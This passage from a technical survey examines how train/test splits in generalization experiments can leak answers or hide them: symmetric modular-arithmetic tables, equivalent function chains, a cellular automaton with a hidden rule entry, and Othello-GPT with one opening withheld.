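| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | · | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | · |

The 20 training cells form ten couples, such as (1, 3) and (3, 1). The swap exchanges the two members of each couple, so it leaves the training set unchanged. Removing only (1, 3) breaks this symmetry, because the swap then turns (3, 1) into a pair that is no longer in the set. The symmetry survives if we remove both. The shift is not a symmetry of this training set, because it turns (1, 3) into the held-out pair (2, 2).

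The held-out sum 2 + 2 = 4 has the same answer as four training pairs: (0, 4), (4, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 1). A learner that has learned the shift can get from (1, 3) to (2, 2). One that has learned only the swap can get from (1, 3) to (3, 1) and back, but never to (2, 2), so it can't infer the answer from these pairs. The method's learned similarity measure fits this account, since it encoded little besides the swap. The training cells most similar to (2, 2) may even have made the prediction worse. They lie in row 2 and column 2, which contain every answer except 4, so a vote among them would favour the wrong answers.

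Tomàs and colleagues checked the account in two more ways. They gave the method a starting measure that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the table for p = 29. It correctly answered exactly those test pairs whose swapped partners were in training. They also reused the training set without doubles, but started from a measure that encoded a different reflection. Accuracy on the doubles was then 100%, so the training data contained enough information to determine them.

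The doubles would be a natural choice for a structured holdout because they are easy to describe and leaving them out keeps 98% of the table in training. An experimenter who saw a score of zero would probably conclude that the learner had only memorized, although the same learner gets nearly everything right when one more pair is removed from training. The failure came from the shape of the split. A random split would almost never reveal the problem. For p = 61 there are 1,830 couples, and the chance that a random half of the table keeps every couple together is less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰.

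The method got the missing cell wrong even when only one was held out. Each cell stays in place under one of the reflections, so the training set without it is still symmetric under that reflection. With two cells held out, the method succeeded only if they stayed in place under different reflections.

Symmetry doesn't fully explain these results, though. The 98% came from a Gaussian kernel, whose similarity decreases with distance. A quadratic kernel reached only 62% after the experimenters had moved 100 random pairs and 91% after 200, even though moving the first pair had already broken the symmetry. For multiplication, the Gaussian kernel scored 13% after 10 moves and 98% after 20. Tomàs and colleagues say that other kernels and models may behave differently on the same splits, and they haven't proved why the method gets stuck.

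### Evidence on transformers

A transformer may avoid this problem because its random initial weights treat the first and second numbers slightly differently. The kernel method normally starts from a measure that treats both numbers alike, so symmetric training data can keep the measure symmetric throughout.

The block that Hu and colleagues removed from the mod 59 table was centred on the diagonal. Their training set was therefore symmetric under the swap, and the holes in their transformers might partly have the same cause as the kernel's failure. A simple test would be to remove the same block plus a few hundred random pairs and see whether the hole closes. Their GPT-2 experiments suggest that it might not, because holes also appeared when the squares had random centres, which would rarely lie on the diagonal. No transformer in these experiments was trained on everything except the doubles,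 so we don't know whether one would score zero on them.

### Swapped pairs in a random split

In a random split, the swap causes the opposite problem because, as in the ordinary addition table, a test pair is an equivalence leak whenever its swapped partner is in training. About half the test pairs leak when half the table is in training, and about 30% leak when 30% is. A program that looked up the two numbers in either order would get those pairs right without doing any arithmetic. Scores near 100% are far above this baseline, but a score of 50% might come from lookup alone.

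Networks seem to benefit from the symmetry, though perhaps not in the way a lookup table would. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations such as x + y tended to need less training data than similar asymmetric ones such as x − y. According to *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), a network with standard training does not learn to give the same answer for a + b and b + a until it groks. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) reports mixed effects from adding swapped copies to the training data. With 4,000 training examples, multiplication went from 60% accuracy to full generalization, but addition, which generalized even without the copies, took about twice as long.

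Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, make the strongest claim, that networks generalize because they acquire the task's symmetries. For modular addition, these are commutativity, which corresponds to the swap, and associativity, which justifies the shift. Across 20 runs per task, networks reliably reached perfect test accuracy once their violations of these laws fell below a certain level. But any network that has learned addition would obey both laws, so this correlation alone doesn't show whether the symmetries cause generalization or result from it. Hwang and Park's better evidence is that networks generalized sooner when trained with methods that encourage the symmetries.

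Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, removed the leak by keeping only one of (a, b) and (b, a) from each couple. For p = 53, a simple two-layer network reached at most 85% accuracy when trained on half of the remaining pairs, but generalized when trained on 80% of them. The drop to 85% may come from training on fewer distinct sums as well as from losing the leak. A random half of the full table includes at least one member of about 75% of the couples, compared with 50% here.

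Another way to close the leak is to put both orders of each pair on the same side of the split, but that would make the training set symmetric under swapping a and b, the condition under which the kernel method failed. Keeping only one order of each pair avoids both problems. Always keeping the order with a > b, however, makes coverage uneven, since 0 never appears in first place and 1 appears there only with 0. Picking the order of each pair at random would even out the coverage without bringing back the leak.

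## Chained functions: new sequences that compute old functions

In an addition table, 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 have the same answer, so putting one in the training set and the other in the test set leaks the answer. Leaks are harder to spot when each case is a small program, because two programs can look different but compute the same function. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on such programs and attribute much of the models' apparent success on new programs to this kind of leak.

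Each program applies a sequence of functions to a string of six different letters. One set of functions contains six string operations. "Sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, "shift" moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet (z becomes a), "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. "Concatenate" and "union" add a second string, and "union" also drops repeated letters. The other set contains six random substitutions, each a one-to-one table that replaces every letter of the alphabet with another.

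No function appears twice in a sequence, so there are 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. In the basic experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained models on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the other 20%. A direct model learns to give only the final string, while a step-by-step model also writes the string after each function. An answer counts as correct only if every letter is right.

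### Equivalent sequences and uneven coverage

Sorting "planet" gives "aelnpt", and shifting that gives "bfmoqu". Shifting first gives "qmbofu", which also sorts to "bfmoqu". The order matters only if the string contains a z. For example, "zodiac" becomes "bdejpa" if sorted first and "abdejp" if shifted first. About 77% of the strings have no z, so a model that had memorized what "sort, shift" does could score 77% on "shift, sort" without having learned to combine functions.

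The two sequences always agree on strings without a z, so they are composition-equivalent over those strings. The shared-equivalence proportion, δ, is the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in the training set. When δ is 0, no test sequence computes the same function as any training sequence.

Pruthi and colleagues' measure of coverage shift by position is, for sequences of k functions,

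D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j KL(test frequencies at position j ‖ training frequencies at position j),

where KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i ln(q_i/p_i). If two functions share a position and one of them fills it in 75% of training sequences but 25% of test sequences, that position contributes 0.5 × ln 3 ≈ 0.55 to the sum. The pair-wise shift, D_pair, makes the same comparison for adjacent pairs of functions. Both measures are infinite if the test uses a function or pair where training never had it, whereas compound divergence cannot exceed 1.

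For the string operations, nobody can list the equivalents by inspection, so Pruthi and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run every sequence on 1,000 random inputs and record how often each two sequences agree.
2. Link two sequences if they agree on more than 1% of the inputs.
3. Treat all sequences connected by a chain of links as one class.
4. Put each whole class in either training or test, which makes δ zero.

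To raise δ, they swap about half the members of a test class with members of a training class, so the test set stays the same size.

### From zero to near-perfect

On random splits of the substitution sequences, direct models scored exactly zero at every length from two to six. Their scores became nearly perfect when the experimenters padded each sequence to seven places with an identity function, which returns the string unchanged.

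The padding made the test easy because it created different sequences that compute the same function. Six substitutions and one identity can be arranged in 5,040 ways, but these compute only 720 functions, each in seven versions that differ only in the position of the identity. In a random 80/20 split, the chance that all six other versions of a test sequence also land in the test set is about 1 in 16,000, so a program could pass by deleting the identity and looking up the remaining substitutions in the training data.

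For the string operations, accuracy rose with the number of equivalents the split shared. In one series of runs with six functions, direct models scored 0.4% with no sharing, 10% with half shared, 45% with 70% shared and 78% with full sharing. Accuracy may have risen slowly at first partly because a single equivalent is not enough. In the substitution experiments, models needed to train on four or five members of a class before they could handle the others.

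*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) had already found that direct models fail on one-to-one functions. Each sequence had five positions, and each position had its own four substitutions plus the identity, giving 3,125 possible sequences. Step-by-step models generalized almost perfectly after training on about 100 of these, but direct models failed even after training on 2,000.

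The direct models' published accuracy was still well above zero. Pruthi and colleagues suggest this is because Ramesh and colleagues averaged over training and test sequences together. That could explain it, because accuracy was per letter with a ten-letter alphabet, so a model that had memorized the 2,000 sequences and guessed on the rest would average about 68%.

Pruthi and colleagues also blame the identity function, but that seems wrong for this experiment. Each substitution could appear at only one position, so moving the identity could not produce another sequence that computed the same function. But when Ramesh and colleagues allowed the same four substitutions at every position, the 3,125 sequences computed only 1,365 distinct functions.

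### Is a 1% threshold too strict?

Two sequences that agree on 1% of inputs are hardly equivalent in the ordinary sense. Pruthi and colleagues chose the low threshold to catch weak relationships, and tested how the results change with higher ones:

| Agreement needed for a link | Accuracy, no sharing | Accuracy, full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
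| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

A 95% agreement threshold does not directly link "sort, shift" and "shift, sort", which agree on only 77% of inputs, so they can end up on opposite sides of the split. Direct models score 84% on this split, and an experimenter who treated it as leak-free because it meets the threshold would conclude that they combine functions well.

The threshold also limits the accuracy a model can reach by copying. In a split with no sharing, no test sequence agrees with any training sequence on more than about the threshold share of inputs, so a model that ran the most similar training sequence could not score much above the threshold. All the accuracies in the middle column except the first are below this limit, and a model could reach 4% by imitating different training sequences on different strings. Copying could therefore explain the 84%.

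However, the 1% threshold also makes the test harder for a reason unrelated to copying. Links form chains, so two sequences can share a class even if they never agree with each other. The 720 six-function sequences fell into only 14 classes, and members of a class tend to end with the same functions. One class of 38 mostly ends in "union, shift" or "concatenate, shift", and another of 24 ends in "union, concatenate". Moving a whole class to the test set therefore removes many examples of its typical ending from training. Swapping members back restores examples of that ending as well as equivalent sequences, and the rise from near zero to 78% may reflect both.

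Two other results suggest that coverage is not the main cause. Raising the threshold can only break classes up, yet accuracy without sharing was still just 8% at a threshold of 25%. The substitutions also gave zero on random splits, where coverage is roughly even. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could measure D_pos and D_pair for the class-based split, then build a second split with the same coverage shift but with equivalents on both sides.

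### Step-by-step models

Step-by-step models were nearly perfect on all the random splits, including the substitutions on which direct models scored zero, but they were still vulnerable to coverage shift. Pruthi and colleagues skewed the sampling so that each position favoured three functions in training and the other three in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as D_pos rose. Strong skew also reduced the number of distinct training sequences, from 360 to 50 at the extreme. Controlling for this reduction made the effect on the string operations smaller, but it was still significant.

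Equivalents affected step-by-step models too. On the string operations, these models sometimes wrote the right final string after wrong intermediate ones, but this never happened on the substitutions, which have no equivalents. Experiments that test whether a model tracks the state of the string should therefore grade every step.

### Different solutions to one programming problem

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The model has to predict a piece of code's output. Different solutions to one problem compute the same function, so they are natural equivalents. The researchers chose nine problems with six solutions each and leaked none, five or all nine. For each leaked problem, they added four of the six solutions to the fine-tuning data. They kept the total number of training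 examples the same.

Leaking substantially raised accuracy on the leaked problems, while accuracy on the others barely improved. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this, so the model was not just recognizing names. The evidence is weaker than in the synthetic task because two solutions to one problem may also share much of their code, and because accuracy improved on a few problems without any leak. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

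### Do the training data determine the missing answers?

The zero on substitutions counts against the models only if their training data determine the answers. For two-function sequences, they almost always do. Suppose "A, B" is missing from training, which includes "A, D", "C, D" and "C, B". To find what "A, B" does to the letter m:

1. Look up what "A, D" does to m. Say the result is q.
2. Find the letter that "C, D" also turns into q. Say it is t.
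3. Look up what "C, B" does to t. That is the answer.

This works because D is one-to-one. If "A, D" applied to m and "C, D" applied to t both give q, then A must turn m into the same letter that C makes from t. Applying B to that letter gives the same output in both cases. This is like filling a gap in an addition table from three other cells.

It is also an example of what Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, the first version of their study of pattern matching, call functional equivalence. Here the fragments "A applied to m" and "C applied to t" are interchangeable. Their principle holds that a learner that generalizes only by swapping such fragments cannot be relied on for inputs that no chain of swaps connects to the training data. (They call the set of connected inputs "coverage", which is a different sense from the coverage of functions and positions.)

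Chang and colleagues tested the principle with two random lookup tables, f₁ and f₂, over 50 symbols. The model saw three symbols and had to output f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). Its chance-level accuracy outside the connected set isn't evidence against transformers. Those inputs required random table entries that training never used, so no learner could have done better.

Swaps do connect most of the missing substitution sequences to the training data, so the principle doesn't explain the zero result there. Another finding from the same study might explain it. Chang and colleagues counted the shared contexts in which two fragments had given the same result, and their model learned test cases with few such contexts much later. In the two-function task, A and C share at most three useful contexts, which are the functions other than A, B and C. Pruthi and colleagues stopped after 100 to 200 epochs, or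 roughly 20,000 to 40,000 updates, so longer training might have changed the result.

### Facts that never served as a second step

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers for much longer. Their task chains facts instead of string functions. From "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step. They generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities. All the facts appeared in training on their own, but only 95% also appeared in two-step combinations. Combinations of the other 5% were reserved for testing.

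An eight-layer transformer fitted its training data after about 14,000 updates, but its accuracy on new combinations of the ordinary facts was then at most 9.2%. After about 50 times as many updates, that accuracy was almost perfect. This is another case of grokking, and it shows that a direct model can learn to chain facts if training continues. It doesn't show that longer training would have worked for the substitutions, because Wang and colleagues also trained on each fact separately and did not hold out whole sequences of relations.

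On combinations of two reserved facts, accuracy was still zero after two million updates. Wang and colleagues traced the cause by copying activations from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the linking entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact in a separate copy of the facts. Training never used the reserved facts as a second step, so storing them in the upper layers would not have reduced the training loss. In Pruthi and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of coverage, although the data still determine the answers for a learner that assumes facts always combine in the same way.

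*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) supports this account. It reports that the model needs direct practice on the second step during training, but can use what it learned from single facts for the first.

The zero result depended on the architecture. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of split but ran the input through the same four layers several times, so that both steps could use one store of facts. With two or more passes, the model learned to combine reserved facts. It failed completely with one pass, as did an ordinary eight-layer transformer that used as much computation as two passes.

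Changing the training data can also help. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that adding identity examples, which map a linking entity to itself, was enough for an ordinary transformer to succeed on new two-step combinations. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a simplified setting. However, this success doesn't prove that the transformers reason step by step, since the 2025 paper found that they still tended to use a shortcut.

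He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case of success without the expected mechanism in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. They trained a model with shared layers and added examples in which every reserved fact needed for a second step appeared as a second step. The model became highly accurate on the held-out combinations after long training, but they could not read the linking entity from its middle layers. That alone is inconclusive, because Chang and colleagues warn that this way of reading activations can miss an intermediate state that the model represents. But the model also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training, unlike models in which they could read the linking entity.

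### Parts that work side by side

Direct models do better when the parts of a task don't depend on each other's output. Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to compare two entities, for example by age, again keeping some facts (10% this time) out of the training comparisons. After long training, the models compared entities correctly even when both facts were reserved. They looked up the two ages in parallel in the lower layers, so they needed to store each fact only once.

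The same distinction helps interpret a result that seems to contradict Pruthi and colleagues' claim that direct models fail on functions they were not trained on. Ramesh and colleagues combined 25 substitutions with 25 rearrangements of the letters' positions. All 625 combinations compute different functions, yet a direct model trained on 250 of them generalized to the rest. A 1% threshold would link some of these combinations, because two rearrangements that differ by one swap agree whenever the two swapped letters are the same, which happens in 10% of strings. But a model that applied a linked combination in place of the correct one would get only those 10% of strings entirely right, so weak equivalents cannot explain the success. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the model generalized partly because substitutions change only which letters appear and rearrangements change only where they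 appear.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, succeeded on a larger scale with plain feedforward networks. They built each task by adding together the weights of several small modules, so that no two combinations gave the same function. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the outputs of held-out combinations, provided there were enough training tasks and good coverage. Accuracy fell when the training tasks split the modules into groups that never mixed. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can then fit the training data equally well.

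## A cellular automaton where similarity gives the wrong answer

Averaging the neighbours of a missing cell in an addition table gives the right answer. Gray instead chose a cellular automaton rule where the cases most similar to any missing case give the wrong answer for it. Gray asked whether a small transformer could still get the missing case right.

### Eight entries, one of them hidden

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that changes in steps. At every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own current value and those of the cells to its left and right. Three cells have eight possible patterns, so a table with eight entries defines the whole rule. Gray's main experiment used Rule 150, or three-way XOR, which gives 1 if the pattern contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise:

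| Pattern | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the entry for 111 is missing. The right answer is 1, but the three patterns that differ from 111 in one cell (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. If each visible pattern votes for its own answer with a weight w(d) that depends on its distance d from 111, then

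votes for 1 − votes for 0 = 3w(2) − 3w(1) − w(3).

If no weights are negative, this is positive only if w(2) is larger than w(1), which would give more weight to less similar patterns. Otherwise the vote is wrong or, at best, tied. The same holds for the other seven entries, because changing any one cell reverses the output of XOR.

Gray proved that several standard methods must get the hidden entry wrong. A majority vote among the nearest one, three, five or all seven visible patterns fails. So does any vote with weights of the form r^d, where r is between 0 and 1, a family that includes the Gaussian kernel. With r = 1/2, 0 gets 1.625 votes and 1 gets 0.75. Gaussian processes and kernel ridge regression choose their weights by solving a set of equations, so Gray proved separately that they also fail.

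Decision trees fail for a different reason. A tree groups patterns by splitting on one cell at a time. If it splits only on the first cell, the missing pattern 111 falls into a group with 100, 101 and 110, whose answers are 1, 0 and 0. Any group that contains 111 and at least one other pattern has one more 0 than 1 among its known answers, so the tree wrongly predicts 0. If 111 is alone in its group, the tree falls back on the overall majority, which is also 0, by four to three. A random forest combines many such trees and makes the same error.

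### How later rows reveal the missing entry

The two-layer transformer received a starting row, predicted the next one, and then used its own prediction as the input for the row after that. Gray computed the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) without the cells whose true neighbourhood was the hidden pattern, 111, so the network never received the correct output for that pattern as a training target at any step.

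But a wrong value for 111 has consequences. Here is a short row, with zeros beyond both ends:

| | Cells 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Starting row | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| True second row | 0 1 0 **1** 0 1 0 |
| True third row | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 |
| Third row if the network gives 0 for 111 | 1 1 **1 0 1** 1 1 |

The loss excludes the fourth cell of the second row, so the network can put 0 there without penalty. That mistake makes three cells in the third row wrong. Their true neighbourhoods are 101, 010 and 101, none of which is hidden, so the loss counts all three errors. These errors can correct the earlier guess only if the training signal passes back through the network's own prediction. Gray made this easier by feeding back the predicted probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1.

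The example also shows that the data can determine the missing entry. If 111 gave 0, the third cell would have the neighbourhood 100 in the second row and would become 1, but in the data it becomes 0, so 111 must give 1. This inference uses only the seven visible entries and the assumption that one table applies at every step, and it doesn't require knowing that the rule is XOR.

Gray used a solver to check whether the hidden outputs were identifiable. It treated each hidden cell as a separate unknown and the later visible cells as equations modulo 2. With one timestep, there were 12.5 unknowns on average and no equations, so the solver recovered the hidden outputs in 0% of cases. With two timesteps, there were 31.4 equations on average, and it recovered them in 100% of cases.

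### How often the network succeeded

Gray hid each of the eight entries in turn and trained ten networks for each. A run counted as a success if accuracy on the hidden entry reached 70%. After 50 epochs, only 8 of the 80 runs had succeeded, four with 010 hidden and four with 101 hidden. Gray then trained ten new networks for 220 epochs for each of the other six entries, and 47 of these 60 runs succeeded. All ten runs succeeded with 001, 011, 100 or 110 hidden, but only three did with 000 hidden and four with 111 hidden.

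A network that always gives the same answer for 111, the hidden entry, scores either 0% or 100% on it, so one with an arbitrary default would look perfect about half the time. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence, because an arbitrary default wouldn't explain it. Accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero, as it would if the network were answering by similarity, until accuracy on the visible cells reached about 85%, and then rose sharply in the successful runs.

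Gray suggests that the visible data don't fully determine some patterns. This seems wrong for XOR, given the solver's result, and the failures look more like training failures. Gray also reports that some networks found a consistent alternative rule on two of the eight patterns. A transformer that sees the whole row and passes probabilities from one step to the next can follow rules that don't fit in an eight-entry table. For example, it could output 0.4 for a hidden cell, which is scored as 0, and then treat the 0.4 as a 1 at the next step.

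The multi-step training was important. Gray hid 8 of the 32 entries of a wider rule, in which each new value depends on five cells. Accuracy on the hidden entries was 96.7% when the network fed back probabilities, 65.5% when it fed back rounded values, and 63.1% when it did not feed back predictions. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.5%, so the last two networks had learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. But rounding did not always prevent success. On Rule 30, another three-cell rule, 10 of 60 runs with rounded values recovered an entry that a vote of the three nearest patterns gets wrong.

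Hiding more entries eventually made the task too hard, but the limit depended on the rule. On the same five-cell rule, accuracy was 99.8% with 14 entries hidden and 55.3% with 16. On another five-cell rule, 8 of 10 runs succeeded with 28 of the 32 entries hidden. Gray attributes the difference to the complexity of the rules. Running a solver at each number of hidden entries would show whether the data still determined the answers when accuracy dropped.

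### Parity or a completed table?

The claim in Gray's title that transformers can learn rules they have "never seen" is slightly too strong. The network saw seven-eighths of the rule directly and the effects of the remaining eighth. The baselines could not use those effects in a comparable way, because nothing made them revise an answer when a later row came out wrong.

A fairer comparison would be a program that stores the eight entries separately, tries both values for the missing one and keeps the value that fits the later rows. It would succeed every time without learning that the rule depends on odd and even numbers. Gray's result therefore rules out a vote among labelled patterns as the explanation, but not a table with one inferred entry.

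The circuit analysis doesn't settle this. Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two networks that scored 100%. In both cases the result had the form of XOR, as it would for any network with that score, because XOR is the only three-cell rule that gets all eight entries right. Other measurements locate the computation in the second layer. A probe could read the XOR of the three cells with only 56.8% accuracy after the first layer but 98.4% after the second, and removing the second layer reduced accuracy on the hidden entry to zero. One neuron averaged 1 when the answer was 1 and 0 when it was 0, but a neuron that only carried the final answer would do the same. Gray also proved that one transformer block can implement any three-cell rule, but the proof uses a lookup table, with eight detectors that each respond to one pattern.

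The proof that similarity fails also depends on how similarity is measured. Gray counts the cells that differ between two patterns and shows that, for patterns at the same position in the row, the network's input vectors preserve this measure however training adjusts them. The argument no longer applies once attention has mixed information from different positions. After the second layer, where XOR is easy to read, 111 may well lie closest to 001, 010 and 100, and a nearest-neighbour program working there would then answer correctly. But the network had to build that representation without the missing label. The proof also does not cover the kernel method of Tomàs and colleagues, which learns its own measure of similarity. Changing the input matters too, since a nearest-neighbour program that compared whole starting rows, positions and timesteps scored about 42% on the hidden entries, not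 zero.

Other researchers hold out whole rules instead of one entry. In *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a two-layer transformer with frozen weights is given the first few steps of an unfamiliar automaton and has to continue them. A lookup table could also do well on this test if every neighbourhood occurs in the steps shown, because it could copy whatever followed each one last time. Hiding one neighbourhood from those steps would combine this test with the single-entry one.

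A model can fail on unfamiliar rules for a simple reason. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a two-layer transformer scored 100 on a known rule but 25.8 on "unseen worlds". It scored only 28.7 on "seen worlds", so novelty explains little of the drop. When the network also had direct access to the 3-by-3 neighbourhood in the latest frame, its scores on seen and unseen worlds both rose to 99.9.

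### Forty-nine pairs of operators

Gray's second benchmark uses seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63: XOR, OR, AND, NOR, NAND, and a shift of the binary digits one place left or right. The network receives five numbers and has to work out which two operators connect the first four, then apply the second operator to the fifth. Given 13, 10, 18, 23 and 32, for example, it should write that 13 XOR 10 is 7 and that 7 OR 32 is 39, because 7 OR 18 is 23.

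There are 49 ordered pairs of operators. For each run, Gray left out one pair and trained on about 3,000 examples of each of the other 48, sampled so that every operator was equally common in each position. This table gives the percent accuracy on some of the left-out pairs. "Learned tables" is a program that works out each operator's truth table from the training examples and then tries every pair.

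| Missing pair | Transformer | Kernel ridge regression | Learned tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2 | 13.8 | 100 |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3 | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4 | 3.2 | 99.8 |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2 | 7.2 | 99.8 |
| OR, then AND | 12.3 | 0.4 | 100 |

Over all 49 pairs, the transformer averaged 41.8% and kernel ridge regression averaged 4.3%. Nearest neighbours scored zero on every pair, but that comparison may mean little because the method copies a complete training answer, so it can never output a pair that was left out of training.

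The transformer did better than these baselines on every pair, so it must have recombined operators to some extent. But it was still wrong more than half the time, although its accuracy on familiar pairs was 88% to 94%. The shortfall seems to come from the network or its training, because the learned-tables program got the OR and AND pair entirely right from the same data. Gray instead attributes the low scores on such pairs to the training data, which has too little signal to tell the two operators apart because their truth tables are similar. Writing out the intermediate result helped, since accuracy on "XOR, then OR" fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when Gray asked for the operator names alone.

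For each score, Gray picked the checkpoint that scored highest on an evaluation set, then measured it on separate test examples. This avoids picking a checkpoint by its score on the test examples themselves. But if the evaluation set included the missing pair, the choice used information about the combination under test, and 41.8% would overstate what a network reaches at the end of training.

Gray presents both experiments as proof of possibility. They show that the architecture can compute something its training targets never contained, but not that large language models usually do so. The results were mixed across seeds and operator pairs, which supports this caution.

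### When the hidden cases leave no trace

The later rows gave Gray's network information about the hidden entry. Without them, a network's answer depends on which of the functions that fit the training data it tends to learn. Abbe and colleagues study this situation, which they call "generalization on the unseen". The network fits every input in one part of the domain perfectly, and the test measures its error on the rest. They found that networks tend to learn formulas with little weight on products of many variables, as their majority-vote example illustrated earlier.

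When each bit is written as +1 or −1, every function of the bits is a unique sum of products of bits, each with a coefficient. The degree of a product is the number of bits in it. Of two functions that fit the training data, the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients ranks lower, starting with the highest-degree products and moving down one degree after each tie. The min-degree interpolator is the one function that ranks lowest.

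If 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, XOR is simply multiplication. For two bits, the product x₀x₁ agrees with x₀ + x₁ − 1 except when both bits are −1. If that pair is missing from training, the simpler formula fits, and it gives −3 where the right answer is +1. For three bits with all three −1 hidden, which is Gray's missing 111, the lower-degree replacement for the product is

x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1.

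It matches the product on the seven visible patterns and gives +7 on the hidden one, where the product is −1.

Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 15 bits to compute a sum of 15 such three-way products, withholding that pattern in the first three bits from training. The networks learned a close approximation of the lower-degree function. A positive value stands for 0, so this function gives the same wrong answer as the similarity votes. Whichever entry of three-way XOR is missing, the min-degree interpolator gives −7 times the right value. This is consistent with the near-zero accuracy of Gray's networks early in training. Later rows exclude the lower-degree function because it no longer fits the training data, so the two results are compatible.

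This preference has been proved for random features models, in which the first layer stays random and only the output weights are trained. The squared size of those weights has to grow roughly as d^k to represent a product of k bits out of d. Gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the training data, so it avoids high-degree products when a function with smaller weights fits too. The proof applies when d is large and the target depends on only a few bits. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) had earlier proposed a low-degree preference for the case in which one bit never changes during training.

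Adding an assumption can change the outcome even when the data stay the same. In one experiment on the sum of 15 products, Abbe and colleagues penalized the transformer whenever shuffling the input positions changed its output. Its mean squared error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. A network that had learned the lower-degree function exactly would have an error of 8, because it would be off by 8 on one-eighth of all strings. The penalty did not exactly fit the task, since the target stays the same when the positions rotate but not under every shuffle.

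The preference also explains one kind of failure on longer problems. Suppose the task is to multiply all the bits, and training includes only strings with at most r bits equal to −1. Some function of degree r or less always fits those strings perfectly. A network with this preference will learn that function and fail on strings with more −1s, however accurate it was in training.

The prediction sometimes fails. When the target was a product of four bits and one of them was frozen in training, a transformer almost recovered the true function if the string had no irrelevant bits, but adding a few was enough to restore the preference for lower-degree functions. Transformers with backward-only attention and no position labels sometimes kept much of the higher-degree term, depending on where the relevant bits were. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization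 on the Unseen*, found that the rule can also fail for inputs with more than two values, for instance when the network receives them as plain integers.

Two recent papers also study this preference. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers favour functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips, whereas XOR's output changes at every flip. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) reuses four of the hidden-pattern tasks to test whether transformers follow the min-degree preference or keep the higher-order products.

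Anyone designing a split on Boolean inputs can compute the min-degree interpolator before training and use it as a baseline. If it predicts the held-out outputs correctly, a network could pass the test just by preferring low-degree functions.

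## Othello: removing a quarter of the game tree

Gray's hidden rule had eight cases, so it was easy to leave one out. A board game has too many positions to list, so a structured holdout has to remove a whole class of games at once. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

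The network, Othello-GPT, is an eight-layer transformer that receives only a list of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is represented by an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that C4 and C5 are neighbours, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

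### Games that open with C5

Black has four possible first moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. To test whether the network had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues generated another 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on these games had an error rate of only 0.02%. The paper leaves it unclear whether that figure covers only C5 games or all the validation games. But even if every error came from C5 games, their error rate would be about 0.08%.

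Memorizing training sequences can't explain this result, because no training game begins with C5. It could hardly have explained the original result either. There are about 24.6 million legal ten-move sequences, more than the number of training games, so almost every validation game is new to the network after a dozen moves. The C5 holdout mainly strengthens the test for the first few moves, where a random split repeats many training sequences.

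The holdout removes sequences, but different sequences can lead to the same board. For example, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4.

| Move | Game opening with C5 | Game opening with D6 |
|---|---|---|
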